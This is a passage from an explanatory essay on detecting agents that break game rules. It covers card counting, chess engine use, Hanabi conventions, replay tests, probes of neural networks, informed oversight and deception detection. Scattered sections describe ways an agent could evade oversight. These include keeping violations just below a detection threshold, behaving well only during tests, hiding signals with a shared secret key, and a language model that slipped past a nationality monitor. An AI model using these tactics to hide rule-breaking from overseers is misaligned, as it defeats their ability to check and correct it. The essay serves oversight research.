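These rates assume that honest scores follow the bell curve. Regan checked this with millions of randomised trials on artificial players, but those trials probably don't cover real players whose ratings are out of date, such as children who are improving fast. *Computer move?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, cites an analysis by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro of 120,000 games from before 2005, when engine help was practically unavailable. They found that the system would have marked at least 92 players as suspicious. At a threshold of 300,000 to 1, chance alone should produce about one false positive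 in that many games. Oxera doesn't state which threshold gave the figure of 92, so the figure may not apply to the test as FIDE uses it.

No comparable figure exists for missed cheats, because the miss rate depends on how cheats use the engine. Suppose a top player normally matches the engine's choice in 60% of the roughly 35 positions counted per game, and cheating adds one more match per game. The expected z-score then reaches 5 only after about 210 games. Yet Oxera points out that one good move at a critical moment may decide a game between top players.

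The formula also doesn't account for *which* positions the player got right. If an honest player finds the best move 90% of the time in an easy position and 10% of the time in a hard one, the probability that he solves only the easy one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that he solves only the hard one is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, yet both results give the same *z*. Turk and Polson prove in general that rearranging the matches among the positions leaves the score unchanged. A cheat could therefore hide engine use in hard positions by playing a little worse in easy ones. Average bet size in blackjack has the same weakness, because it doesn't measure whether the large bets came at high counts.

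### Base rates and the costs of error

A test with 90% power and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 is 900 times as likely to flag a violator as an honest player. The probability that a flagged player is a violator also depends on how common violators are. Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in face-to-face chess, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 online.

| Violators before the test | Chance that a flagged player is a violator |
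|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 200 | 82% |
| 1 in 50 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

The last row may be the most relevant to learned agents. If the developers gave an agent memory and trained it on winnings alone in a game where counting pays well, the tester has good reason to expect a violation before seeing any play.

If a wrong accusation does *C* times as much harm as a missed violation, the tester should accuse only when the posterior odds of a violation exceed *C* to 1. For *C* = 100, the chance of a violation must be above 99%, which only the last row satisfies. For face-to-face chess, where 1 in 10,000 players cheat, the likelihood ratio must be about a million. With 90% power, that requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.1 million, or a threshold a little above *z* = 4.75.

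This is close to Regan's own practice. He treats *z* = 5 as the level that can justify a judgement on statistics alone. About one honest player in 160 reaches 2.5 by chance, but that level can be enough when there is physical or other evidence. For example, if an arbiter has found a phone hidden in a toilet, the prior odds of cheating are already high.

An opponent's suspicion is much weaker evidence. PedroPinhata's *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* reports two experiments by the grandmaster and economist David Smerdon. In a small tournament where he secretly gave some players engine moves, 69% of accusations were correct, and the best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. When more than 4,000 people used an engine to judge complete games, about 54% of their answers were correct, barely better than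 guessing.

Testing many players also produces false alarms. An organiser who tests 5,000 honest players at a false-positive rate of 0.001 should expect five flags. Regan notes that FIDE events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so a few honest players will get a screening result with odds of 30,000 to 1 against it.

Testing one player repeatedly has a similar effect, because the chance of a false alarm keeps growing if the tester checks after every game and stops at the first alarming result. Turk and Polson's solution is a running product that starts at 1. After each game, the tester multiplies it by a factor that depends on how unusual the game was. The factor is about 4.45 for a result that honest play produces once in 100 games, and 0.64 for an ordinary one. For an honest player, the factors average at most 1, so the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The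 tester can therefore check after every game and flag the player if the product reaches 100.

In their simulations, the running total never reached 100 in any of 400 honest matches of up to 60 games. The method caught 98% of players who relied heavily on an engine, typically after 14 games, but only 46% of moderate users and almost no light ones. These detection rates may not hold for real cheats, because the simulated cheats played better just after a hard position, which is the pattern the method is designed to detect. The running total could also be used with other evidence, such as a blackjack agent's bets across successive shoes.

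### Success beyond what the messages convey

The bridge and chess tests require someone to name a code or an engine in advance. The *convention gap*, the measure that Fukushima and colleagues introduced in September 2026 and used to compare levels of off-belief learning in Hanabi, needs no named code:

convention gap = average predicted failure probability − actual failure rate.

The prediction uses only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and ranks from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Eight cards that match the hints remain unseen: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one each of the blue 2 and 5, and two blue 4s. Three of these fit, so playing the card has a 5/8 chance of failing, provided the hints reveal nothing about the other cards in the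 hand. If such plays nearly always succeed, the player must be getting information from somewhere else.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown. If the gap reliably differs from zero, at least one of these conditions fails.

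| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People partnered with a program | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of hand-written programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Off-belief learning trains level-1 agents to read hints literally, so their small gap is a useful check on the measure. In another check, with simulated partners built to meet all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays. The near-zero gap for the hand-written programs is less informative because 82% of their plays could not fail given the literal information, so those plays could not produce a gap.

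Fukushima and Puphal's October 2026 follow-up study repeated the human measurement on 1,858 separately collected games and found a gap of 27.6 points. Both collections come from an online community that teaches its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. The gap also doesn't measure skill. The people in the first collection had a larger gap than the level-5 agents, but they averaged 18.5 out of 25 while the agents averaged 24.2.

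Fukushima and Puphal then looked for the situations that produced the gap. They searched for patterns in half of the games and measured them in the other half, to guard against chance matches from trying many codes. For the level-5 agents, three quarters of the gap came from playing a card immediately after the partner named its colour. These plays were expected to fail 41% of the time but failed only 0.8%, so the agents were evidently treating a colour hint as an instruction to play.

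People also used the "finesse", a convention that the community teaches but the agents hardly used. After a colour hint about one card, people sometimes played a *different* card that no hint had ever pointed to. In 193 such plays, the predicted failure rate was 69.6% and the actual rate was 5.7%. An overseer who did not know about the finesse could have discovered it from the difference between these rates.

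The gap cannot show whether the extra information was legitimate. A partner who prefers to point out playable cards also creates a gap, and in one simulation, pairing such a partner with a player that played whatever card the hint pointed to gave 15.5 points. A player who secretly saw his own cards would create a gap too. In bridge, extra success could come from a secret signal or from skilful inference from the bidding, which is allowed.

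A gap near zero does not show that the players followed the rules either, since opposite effects can cancel. When level-1 agents played with level-5 partners in one seating order, their gap was 0.1 points overall but −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to. The agents failed far more often than predicted on those cards and slightly less often than predicted on the rest.

Success is a good measure in Hanabi because the effect is large. If plays were independent, about 60 plays would be enough to detect a 26-point gap at the standard used for blackjack. In blackjack, success means winnings, and a test based on winnings would again require hundreds of thousands of hands.

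### Replaying the agent with different cards

A tester with access to the agent can test it directly, which is much better than waiting for revealing hands to appear in the game records. In a *counterfactual replay*, she gives the agent two histories that differ in one chosen respect and compares its actions. If the permitted information is the same in both, any difference in the action probabilities breaks the rule that actions may depend only on permitted information.

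For a blackjack agent that is about to bet, the replay works as follows.

1. Take a history from a real or simulated shoe.
2. Make a copy in which the earlier cards give a different count but the permitted information is the same. If the rule permits the agent to use past results, the wins and losses must also match.
3. Reset the agent's memory, including any saved files, and feed it the first history from the shuffle onwards.
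4. Record the probability of each bet.
5. Reset the memory again and repeat with the second history.

A counter would have bet differently in the two shoes, so if both histories contain the same earlier bets, at least one may describe a situation she would never have been in. The tester can avoid this by changing only cards that appeared after the agent's last decision, such as those the dealer drew at the end of the previous round. The agent's earlier play then still fits the cards it had seen, but the count changes by only a few points, so the effect is smaller. Testing both kinds of pair is sensible.

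The four-card game needs only two replays, one with a black first card and one with a red one, if the tester can read the agent's probabilities. If she can see only its choices, she has to repeat the replays. An agent that always stakes after black and always passes after red is easy to catch. An agent that ignores the colour has at most a 1/4 chance of producing that result in a pair of replays, so five pairs in a row have a probability of at most 1/1,024. Small differences take much longer. To detect a difference of 0.03 between probabilities near one half, she needs

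*n* = 2 × ½ × ½ × (4.37/0.03)² ≈ 10,600

replays of each colour. If the tester can fix the program's random numbers, using the same ones in both histories can remove much of this noise.

Fukushima and colleagues used a similar test to check that none of their hand-written Hanabi programs could see its own cards. They took 1,719 situations from games and kept everything the program was allowed to see, but redrew its hidden cards and the deck, about 112,000 times in total. No program changed its action. They also built four programs that looked at hidden information, and the test detected all four. A blackjack tester should likewise try the replay on a known counter and on a program that follows the basic strategy chart, to confirm that it flags only the counter.

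A clean result covers only the histories tested. If *N* independent, randomly chosen pairs show no difference, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*N* of all such pairs would show one. For 1,719 situations, the limit is about 0.17%, or somewhat higher if many came from the same games.

In some games the tester can work out how small this limit has to be. In van der Genugten's game, a player who always bets the minimum loses about 0.005 minimum stakes per round. At a true count of about +6, the edge is roughly 2.5%, so raising the bet to fifty times the minimum adds an expected 49 × 0.025 ≈ 1.2 minimum stakes. An agent that raised its bet only at such counts would have to do so in about 0.4% of rounds to break even. The tester could compare about 750 randomly chosen histories with copies in which the count is zero, and be 95% confident of catching an agent that breaks the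 rule this often. The tester would catch it sooner by choosing histories with extreme counts.

That reasoning assumes that the agent's violations depend on the cards in an ordinary way. A developer could make an agent start counting only after a rare sequence of bets, which random histories would almost certainly never contain. The tester also has to check that her copy has the same weights, memory and software as the agent that enters the tournament. Replay compares only actions, so it cannot enforce a rule about how the agent chooses them.

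## Why play alone may not reveal the method

Suppose the organisers of the four-card game adopt a rule on method, "Do not remember cards", and two agents enter. Every player starts each deal with a stack of 10 units and can see it throughout.

- The *rememberer* stores the colour of the first card. It makes the optional bet on red if that card was black and passes if it was red.
- The *stack reader* has no memory. It makes the optional bet if its stack is below 10 and passes otherwise.

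Only the rememberer breaks the rule, but the two agents make the same choice in every deal that can occur, because the compulsory bet always leaves the stack at 9 after a black card and at 11 after a red one. Both gain 1/6 unit per deal.

### Why more records do not help

Let *D* be a complete record of *n* deals, with every card, stack and bet. The cards have the same probability whichever agent is playing, because neither can affect the shuffle. Given the cards, each agent makes exactly one sequence of bets, and it is the same sequence for both. So for every possible record,

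P(*D* | rememberer) = P(*D* | stack reader).

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the test does not change the odds. A referee who thought the two agents equally likely before the test will still think so after ten billion deals.

Random play doesn't change this. Suppose one agent bets with probability *b* after a black card and *r* after a red one, and another bets with probability *b* at a stack of 9 and *r* at 11. Each decision contributes the same factor to the probability of the observed play under each agent, so the ratio of those probabilities is still 1.

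A rule on dependence avoids the problem by treating the two agents alike. If the permitted information includes neither the card nor the stack, both break the rule. If it includes the stack, both obey, because the stack already reveals the colour. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) is about companies that infer private facts, such as a pregnancy, from data like shopping records. It calls one variable a *perfect proxy* for another if each can be worked out from the other with certainty. In the four-card game, the stack is a perfect proxy for the first card.

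### Histories that cannot occur

The two agents would act differently if the card and the stack disagreed. An investigator can show each a black card but leave the stack at 10, which never happens in the real game. The rememberer then bets and the stack reader passes.

| First card | Stack | Can occur? | Rememberer | Stack reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9 | Yes | Bets | Bets |
| Red | 11 | Yes | Passes | Passes |
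| Black | 10 | No | Bets | Passes |
| Red | 10 | No | Passes | Passes |
| Black | 11 | No | Bets | Passes |
| Red | 9 | No | Passes | Bets |

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) call such situations *unreachable* in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. These positions are valid, but no way of playing leads to them, so a tester has to modify the game to produce them. The researchers rebuilt Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid while avoiding five enemies, so that they could edit any position. When they filled in one segment before the start, a trained agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its usual level, even though the change left the agent no further from finishing the level.

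That result also shows why a single odd action proves little, since an unfamiliar input alone may make a network act strangely. The investigator should therefore compare the agent's actions on a black card and a red card, both at a stack of 10. The stack reader receives the same observation both times, so it must act the same way, even if the action is strange.

Even this pair can fail to reveal a violation. Suppose an agent bets only if the card was black and the stack is below 10. At a stack of 10 it passes after either colour, as the stack reader does, even though it uses its memory. The investigator can catch it by trying both colours at a stack of 9. Testing both colours at 9, 10 and 11 takes six histories and reveals any use of the card at those stacks.

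An investigator running the agent in a simulator can construct these histories by sending it a false stack. In a live game, the dealer can settle both bets at the end of the deal, which actually leaves the stack at 10. A casino with only old records cannot do either of these things.

Even tests in a simulator cannot reveal some agents' methods. Suppose a third agent receives only the cards. After the first card, it updates a private tally of its winnings, deletes the card, and bets if the tally has fallen. A tester cannot show it a black card and leave the tally unchanged, because the agent computes the tally from the card. Whatever cards it receives, it plays exactly like the rememberer. The drafters would have to decide whether it "remembers cards", and an investigator would have to examine its internal state to learn what it stores.

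Reward training doesn't determine which of these methods an agent learns, because they all earn the same reward. *Explore-Go* (2024), a paper on how trained agents cope with unfamiliar situations, argues that an agent is less likely to rely on correlations that hold only in training if it learns from more of the situations it can reach. More exploration wouldn't help here, because the card and the stack agree in every reachable situation. The organisers could make them disagree by varying the starting stack during training, but then the card would predict the next draw better than the stack, and training would favour the rememberer.

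### Variables that nobody has named

Often the record contains evidence of the method, but nobody has tested for the right variable. Datta and colleagues give the example of a retailer that advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest a pregnancy. To hide this, it also sends the advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and who ignore advertising anyway, so that overall, pregnancy no longer predicts who receives them.

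An agent could do something similar in a tournament that mixes deals for money with an equal number of practice deals. It bets after black in the money deals and after red in the practice deals. Over the whole record, it bets after half of the black cards and half of the red ones, so a test for a link between bets and colour finds none. Yet it gains the full 1/6 unit in every money deal. A tester who thought to separate the two kinds of deal would need only about ten money deals to notice.

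In blackjack, the tester does not have to guess the player's scheme. Varying the bets is profitable only if the large bets come when the odds are good, so she can compare the bets with the calculated value of each round. But her calculation can include only the advantages she knows about. Comparing Phil Ivey's bets with the cards already dealt would have missed his technique, because he got his information from the backs of the cards.

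A general-purpose monitor might recognise exploits that nobody has listed. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, one with misbehaviour and one without. Most models that missed fewer violations also raised more false alarms. The researchers then trained a small model on 153,581 labelled examples to see whether training on known misbehaviour would help it recognise new forms. It improved mainly on cases similar to its training examples and did not reliably recognise unfamiliar strategies.

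Cases in which a model exploits a loophole were the hardest to collect, partly because it is difficult to predict which loopholes a model will find. Yang and colleagues kept such a case only if two experts agreed that it was an exploit, so real exploits may be harder to recognise than the ones in their test.

### Cover play

A player who expects to be watched can also disguise her play. According to *controlling the table*, an advice article for card counters, raising a bet from one $25 chip to four "doesn't look too bad" at a table with a $25 minimum. Staff watch a $100 table more closely, so a counter there needs a very good "act" to avoid being barred.

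A card counter gives up a lot of profit by keeping her raises small. Her extra profit is proportional to the size of the raise, so her results for intermediate raises lie proportionally between those van der Genugten gives for constant minimum bets and for fiftyfold raises.

| Largest bet, in minimum stakes | Average result per round, in minimum stakes |
|---|---|
| 50 | +0.070 |
| 20 | +0.024 |
| 10 | +0.009 |
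| 4 | about 0 |
| 2 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.005 |

A card counter who never bets more than four times the minimum roughly breaks even. With fewer decks the count varies more, so the same increase in bets would earn more.

This disguise may deceive a supervisor who looks for dramatic raises, but it doesn't defeat a correlation test, because shrinking every raise by the same factor leaves the correlation between bets and counts unchanged at about 0.7. To lower the correlation, the counter has to skip raises in some favourable rounds. If she raises her bet fiftyfold in only one favourable round in fifteen, chosen at random, she breaks even, and the correlation is still about 0.16. A tester could detect that in about 700 hands, or more after allowing for the dependence between hands from the same shoe.

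Counters also have to hide the way they play their hands. In 1986 Donald Schlesinger published the "Illustrious 18", a list of the most valuable departures from basic strategy, to save counters from memorising more than 200. Zender and Uyal recommend in *Using the Illustrious 18 as a Defensive Tool* that casinos use the list to identify counters. A counter who avoids these plays to escape notice gives up the most valuable departures.

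A program can calculate how much it can gain without much risk of detection. In the four-card game, it gains (*b* − *r*)/6 per deal. Suppose the tester compares how often it bets after each colour over *N* deals and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 honest players. If the program bets about half the time and accepts a 10% chance of detection, it can raise *b* − *r* to about 1.81/√*N*, which gives a total gain of about 0.3 × √*N* units.

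| Deals in the record | Gain with a 10% risk of detection | Gain from full exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 units | 1,667 units |
| 1,000,000 | 302 units | 166,667 units |

To avoid detection, an agent must therefore give up about 98% of its possible profit over 10,000 deals, and more over a longer record. The test limits the damage even when it detects no agents, provided that the tester has chosen the right variable.

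An agent may also follow the rule only during tests. It can do this without understanding what a test is. If training penalised counting only when some recognisable feature was present, such as a fresh shoe at the start of every replay, the agent could learn to count whenever that feature was absent. Running more tests with the same feature would not expose the counting. A more capable system might work out when it is being tested. But to benefit from counting, the agent still has to do it in real games, so the tester should compare its play in tests with its tournament record.

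### Overseeing an agent that knows more

Saunders's rare checks were a response to the *informed oversight problem*, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. Because the overseer doesn't know what the agent knew when it acted, she may give a plagiarised essay the same reward as an original one, which leaves the agent no incentive to write original essays.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the problem formally. An agent A produces an action *y* whose true value to the overseer B is *U*(*y*), and B gives it a reward *B*(*y*). Maximising the reward amounts to maximising the true value if *B*(*y*) is an *efficient* estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict in which direction the estimate is wrong. An agent that has copied its essay knows that the overseer's estimate is too high.

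An overseer more intelligent than the agent may still fail, because the agent may have thought of something she did not. In one of jessicat's examples, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and submits part of its solution. The overseer can find solutions, but most of them conflict with the agent's part, so she can't tell whether that part belongs to any complete solution.

Secret codes are a more serious case. Suppose two bridge programs share a secret list of coin tosses. When leading, the first program places its card vertically if it holds a high card in the suit and horizontally if not, but reverses this whenever the next toss on the list is tails. Anyone without the list sees a vertical card half the time, whatever the program holds. Even the most intelligent analyst could not find the signal from the leads alone, although the partner's later play might reveal it.

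Giving the overseer a copy of everything the agent observes is not enough either. In the four-card game, she would see both the card and the stack and still not know which one the agent used. The agent may also understand its observations better than she does. Suppose it has trained on millions of deals from a machine that shuffles badly and has learned which cards tend to follow which. The overseer sees the same cards, but the pattern is stored in the agent's weights, and she would have to discover it for herself.

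She could refuse to reward any action whose merits she does not understand. This is safer, but it also rules out good actions whose reasons are hard to discover, so the agent may end up no better than she is.

Christiano suggested adding a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's evaluation of the agent's action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose a bet scores 10 if the overseer does not know that it relied on counting and 2 if she does, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 3. The agent gets 5 if it explains and 10 if it doesn't, so it stays silent. A bonus of 9 would make it explain, but would also give it a reason to choose complicated actions, because there is more to explain about them.

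A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of jessicat's text, describes when an agent's explanations can work. An agent that has solved a Sudoku can prove it by showing the full solution, so it is easy to reward. But if the overseer wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages, the agent can give a short proof that a picture contains a message, but not that it contains none. An agent's claim that it did not count cards is similar, because two replays can refute it but no short demonstration can prove it.

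The other main proposal lets the overseer see the agent's reasoning as well as its action. She would then have all the information the agent had, but jessicat notes that she must also understand something about how the agent thinks. The research plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, includes an optional tool for judging whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". The plan depends on several other parts that ARC has yet to get working. Saunders's checks require less understanding, but they must have some chance of detecting each violation.

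### What the agent believes and wants

Accusing an agent of deceit goes further than describing how it computes its bets. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because the label depends on what the system believes and wants.

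They illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. To deceive its owner strategically, it would have to whine in order to make the owner believe it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit.

Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a language model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It might have planned to hide what it was doing, or it might just have learned a reflex to write more harshly about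 some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely, but the summaries alone do not show which explanation is right.

People often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions, because they can assume that it wants things like food and safety. With a language model, both beliefs and goals are uncertain, so many combinations could explain the same action. Tests that change the situation may also change the model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini abandon the claim. They concluded that Gemini was better described as holding a false belief about itself than as lying.

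Behaviour may still settle such questions. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what it does, including in new situations. On this view, well-chosen tests can rule out many explanations. If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

Organisers can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving intentions out of the rule. Smith and colleagues mention that one could simply measure whether a system behaves differently when it is more obvious that it is being evaluated. A tournament could disqualify an agent that counts cards only when it isn't being tested, without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

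### Whether the method matters

If two agents play identically in every case that can arise, the organisers may have no reason to care which method each one uses. The rememberer and the stack reader win the same money on the same deals. Banning only the rememberer would not help the casino or any other player, and enforcing the ban would require access to every entrant's program. Enforcement can also harm the enforcer. Zender told Freakonomics that many casinos put so much time and effort into deterring card counters that they "cut their own throats".

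Datta and colleagues partly support this position. They list four properties that a definition of "using" a protected fact should have:

1. A program uses the fact if it receives it as an input and changing that input alone can change the output.
2. A program that uses the fact still does so if it works the fact out from another input instead of receiving it.
3. Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
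4. A program does not use the fact if its inputs are statistically independent of it.

By the second property, the organisers should treat an agent that infers the card's colour from the stack the same way as one that is told the colour. But Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can have all four properties.

The four-card game shows why. Suppose an agent receives a coin toss, the stack and the first card. It bets on heads and passes on tails, but does the reverse if the card and the stack disagree. By property 1, it uses the card. Now suppose it works out the card from the stack instead of receiving it. By property 2, it still uses the card. But the card and the stack can no longer disagree, so the agent follows the coin and ignores the stack. By properties 3 and 4, it does not use the card, which is a contradiction.

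Datta and colleagues therefore define use by the intermediate steps in the program's code. Organisers who want a rule on method have to do something similar. That gives organisers who care only about losses in a game that never changes another reason to prefer a rule on dependence.

The method starts to matter when the game changes. The table shows what each agent would gain per deal if it kept its present strategy.

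| Change to the game | Rememberer | Stack reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The dealer settles both bets at the end | 1/6 | 0 |
| The starting stack is 10 or 12 at random | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| The starting stack is 20 | 1/6 | 0 |
| The agent's memory is cleared before the optional bet | 0 | 1/6 |
| The dealer returns the first card and reshuffles | 0 | 0 |

Organisers who want to stop the profit without reshuffling need to know which agent they have, because clearing the memory has no effect on the agent that reads the stack, and settling bets late has no effect on the one that remembers. They also need to know the method to predict how an agent will play under another casino's procedures.

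Larger games also make it hard to establish that two agents play identically in every reachable situation. The four-card game has only two situations to check before the optional bet. Blackjack has far too many to check, so records can show only that the agents agreed in the situations that came up. Even if the rules stay the same, two agents with matching records may play differently in a shoe that neither has seen.

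## Inspecting the network for the forbidden computation

The rememberer and the stack reader make the same bets in every deal that can occur, so an investigator cannot tell them apart by watching ordinary play. An investigator with access to the network can also examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. The main tool is a *probe*, a simple model trained to estimate a chosen quantity, such as a card count, from that activity. To find out whether the count affects the bets, the investigator also has to change the count represented in that activity and see whether the bets change.

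### Testing a suspected card counter

Suppose the suspect is a recurrent blackjack agent, whose hidden state *h* carries everything it remembers from earlier rounds.

1. Run the agent through many simulated shoes. Before each bet, save the hidden state and the true count, which the simulator can calculate exactly.
2. Train a linear probe, which estimates the count as *w*·*h* + *b*. Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Test the probe on shoes that it did not see in training.
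3. Train the same kind of probe on controls. The first uses the hidden state of an untrained copy of the network. The second uses only the information that the agent is allowed to use, such as past results. The third tries to predict random numbers instead of the count.
4. Change the internal count. Adding Δ*w*/|*w*|² to the hidden state raises the probe's estimate by exactly Δ.
5. Check whether the bets change as they do when the real count rises by Δ. For comparison, make equally large changes to the hidden state in random directions.

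If moving the internal count from 0 to +4 makes the agent bet as it does in shoes where the count really is +4, and the random changes have little effect, that is strong evidence that the agent uses a count to set its bets.

The controls rule out less interesting explanations for a successful probe. A network with random weights still mixes past cards into its hidden state, so a probe can recover part of the count even from an untrained copy. Past results also reveal a little about the count. If a probe given only those results does as well as one given the hidden state, the agent may not be remembering anything forbidden. The random numbers check whether the probe is so flexible that it can fit anything. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used this control on a network with 16,384 activations in each layer.

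Even a probe that beats all three controls shows only that the information is present. The running count is a sum, so if the network merely stored a list of past cards, a linear probe could add up their values. A commenter on *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, a forum post about computation that doesn't show in a model's behaviour, argues that a probe can extract the answer to a hard problem only if the network has done nearly all the computation. This is a good argument for a difficult chess position but not for a card count, which is easy to compute.

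The agent may also keep a count that never affects its bets. It would then break a rule against counting but not a rule against basing bets on the count. The probe would give the same result for this agent as for one that uses its count to bet, so only the intervention in steps 4 and 5 can distinguish them.

A failed probe does not show that the count is absent. The network may store it in a form the probe cannot read, or in a layer the investigator did not examine. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero probes for threats and for differences in the number of pieces did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones.

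Interventions can mislead too. McGrath and colleagues warn that changing a network's activity may put it in a state it never reaches in normal use, where its behaviour is little evidence of how it normally works. The investigator can reduce this risk by copying in a hidden state recorded from a real shoe with a different count, although that state will also differ in other ways.

### The two agents of the four-card game

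The four-card game shows what each test can establish. As before, the stack is 9 after a black first card and 11 after a red one.

| Test | Rememberer | Stack reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the memory for the first card's colour | Succeeds every time | There is no memory to probe |
| Probe all internal activity during the decision | Succeeds every time | Succeeds every time, because the stack reveals the colour |
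| After a black card, copy in the memory from a red deal | Passes instead of betting | Still bets |
| After a black card, replace the internal signal for a stack of 9 with the one for 11 | Still bets | Passes instead of betting |

An investigator who probed all the activity at once would wrongly conclude that both agents remember the card. Probing the memory separately avoids this mistake, but many agents use their memory for something else, so she still needs the interventions.

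She should also make each change in both directions. Suppose an agent bets if *either* its memory or its stack indicates a black card. After a black card, giving it the memory from a red deal has no effect, because its stack of 9 still indicates black. After a red card, giving it the memory from a black deal makes it bet, which shows that it uses its memory.

The agent that converts the first card into a private tally of its winnings is harder to classify. If the tally starts at zero in each deal, it is −1 after black and +1 after red, so storing the tally is the same as storing the colour. If the tally carries over between deals, it also depends on earlier results, which a stored colour would not. A probe for total winnings would then show which of the two the agent stores.

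### Board positions in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-studied example of a network that keeps track of a game without being instructed to. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves and had to predict a legal next move. Its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time.

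They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% for probes trained on an untrained copy of the network. Two-layer probes, which can combine several features, misclassified only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the untrained copy.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, while the original predictions would have averaged 2.68 on the same altered boards. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce.

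*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network does store the board in a simple linear form, contrary to what Li and colleagues had concluded. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for a probe for "black, white or empty".

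The difference arises because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe cannot combine two facts in this way. An investigator who had tried only the linear probe for colours might have concluded that the network hardly tracked the board. Describing discs as "mine" or "yours" also made the intervention simpler, since adding a single direction to the network's activity changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors. Later in 2023, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reported that a linear probe works even on a version of Othello-GPT with one layer.

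*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to single neurons. It fits a short set of if-then rules to each neuron to predict its activity from the board position. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the rules explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The others may contribute to computations spread across many neurons, or follow rules too long for the method to capture.

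Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But in most positions with the matching pattern, the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must have other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had seen signs of this in the second half of the game, when the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished working out the state of the board.

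*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) questions how much of the board such networks learn. The researchers took networks trained to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. When the output board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The researchers suggest that a network may recover only "enough of" the board to work out what is legal. This is compatible with the high accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probe, because an accuracy of 99.6% per square would still leave at least one error on about 23% of boards if errors on different squares were independent.

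A blackjack agent may likewise keep only as much of the count as it needs. An agent with just two bet sizes needs to track only whether the next round is favourable, so it may not distinguish a count of +5 from one of +6. Because a probe for the exact count could do badly on such an agent, the investigator should also train one to predict whether the count is above the break-even point.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

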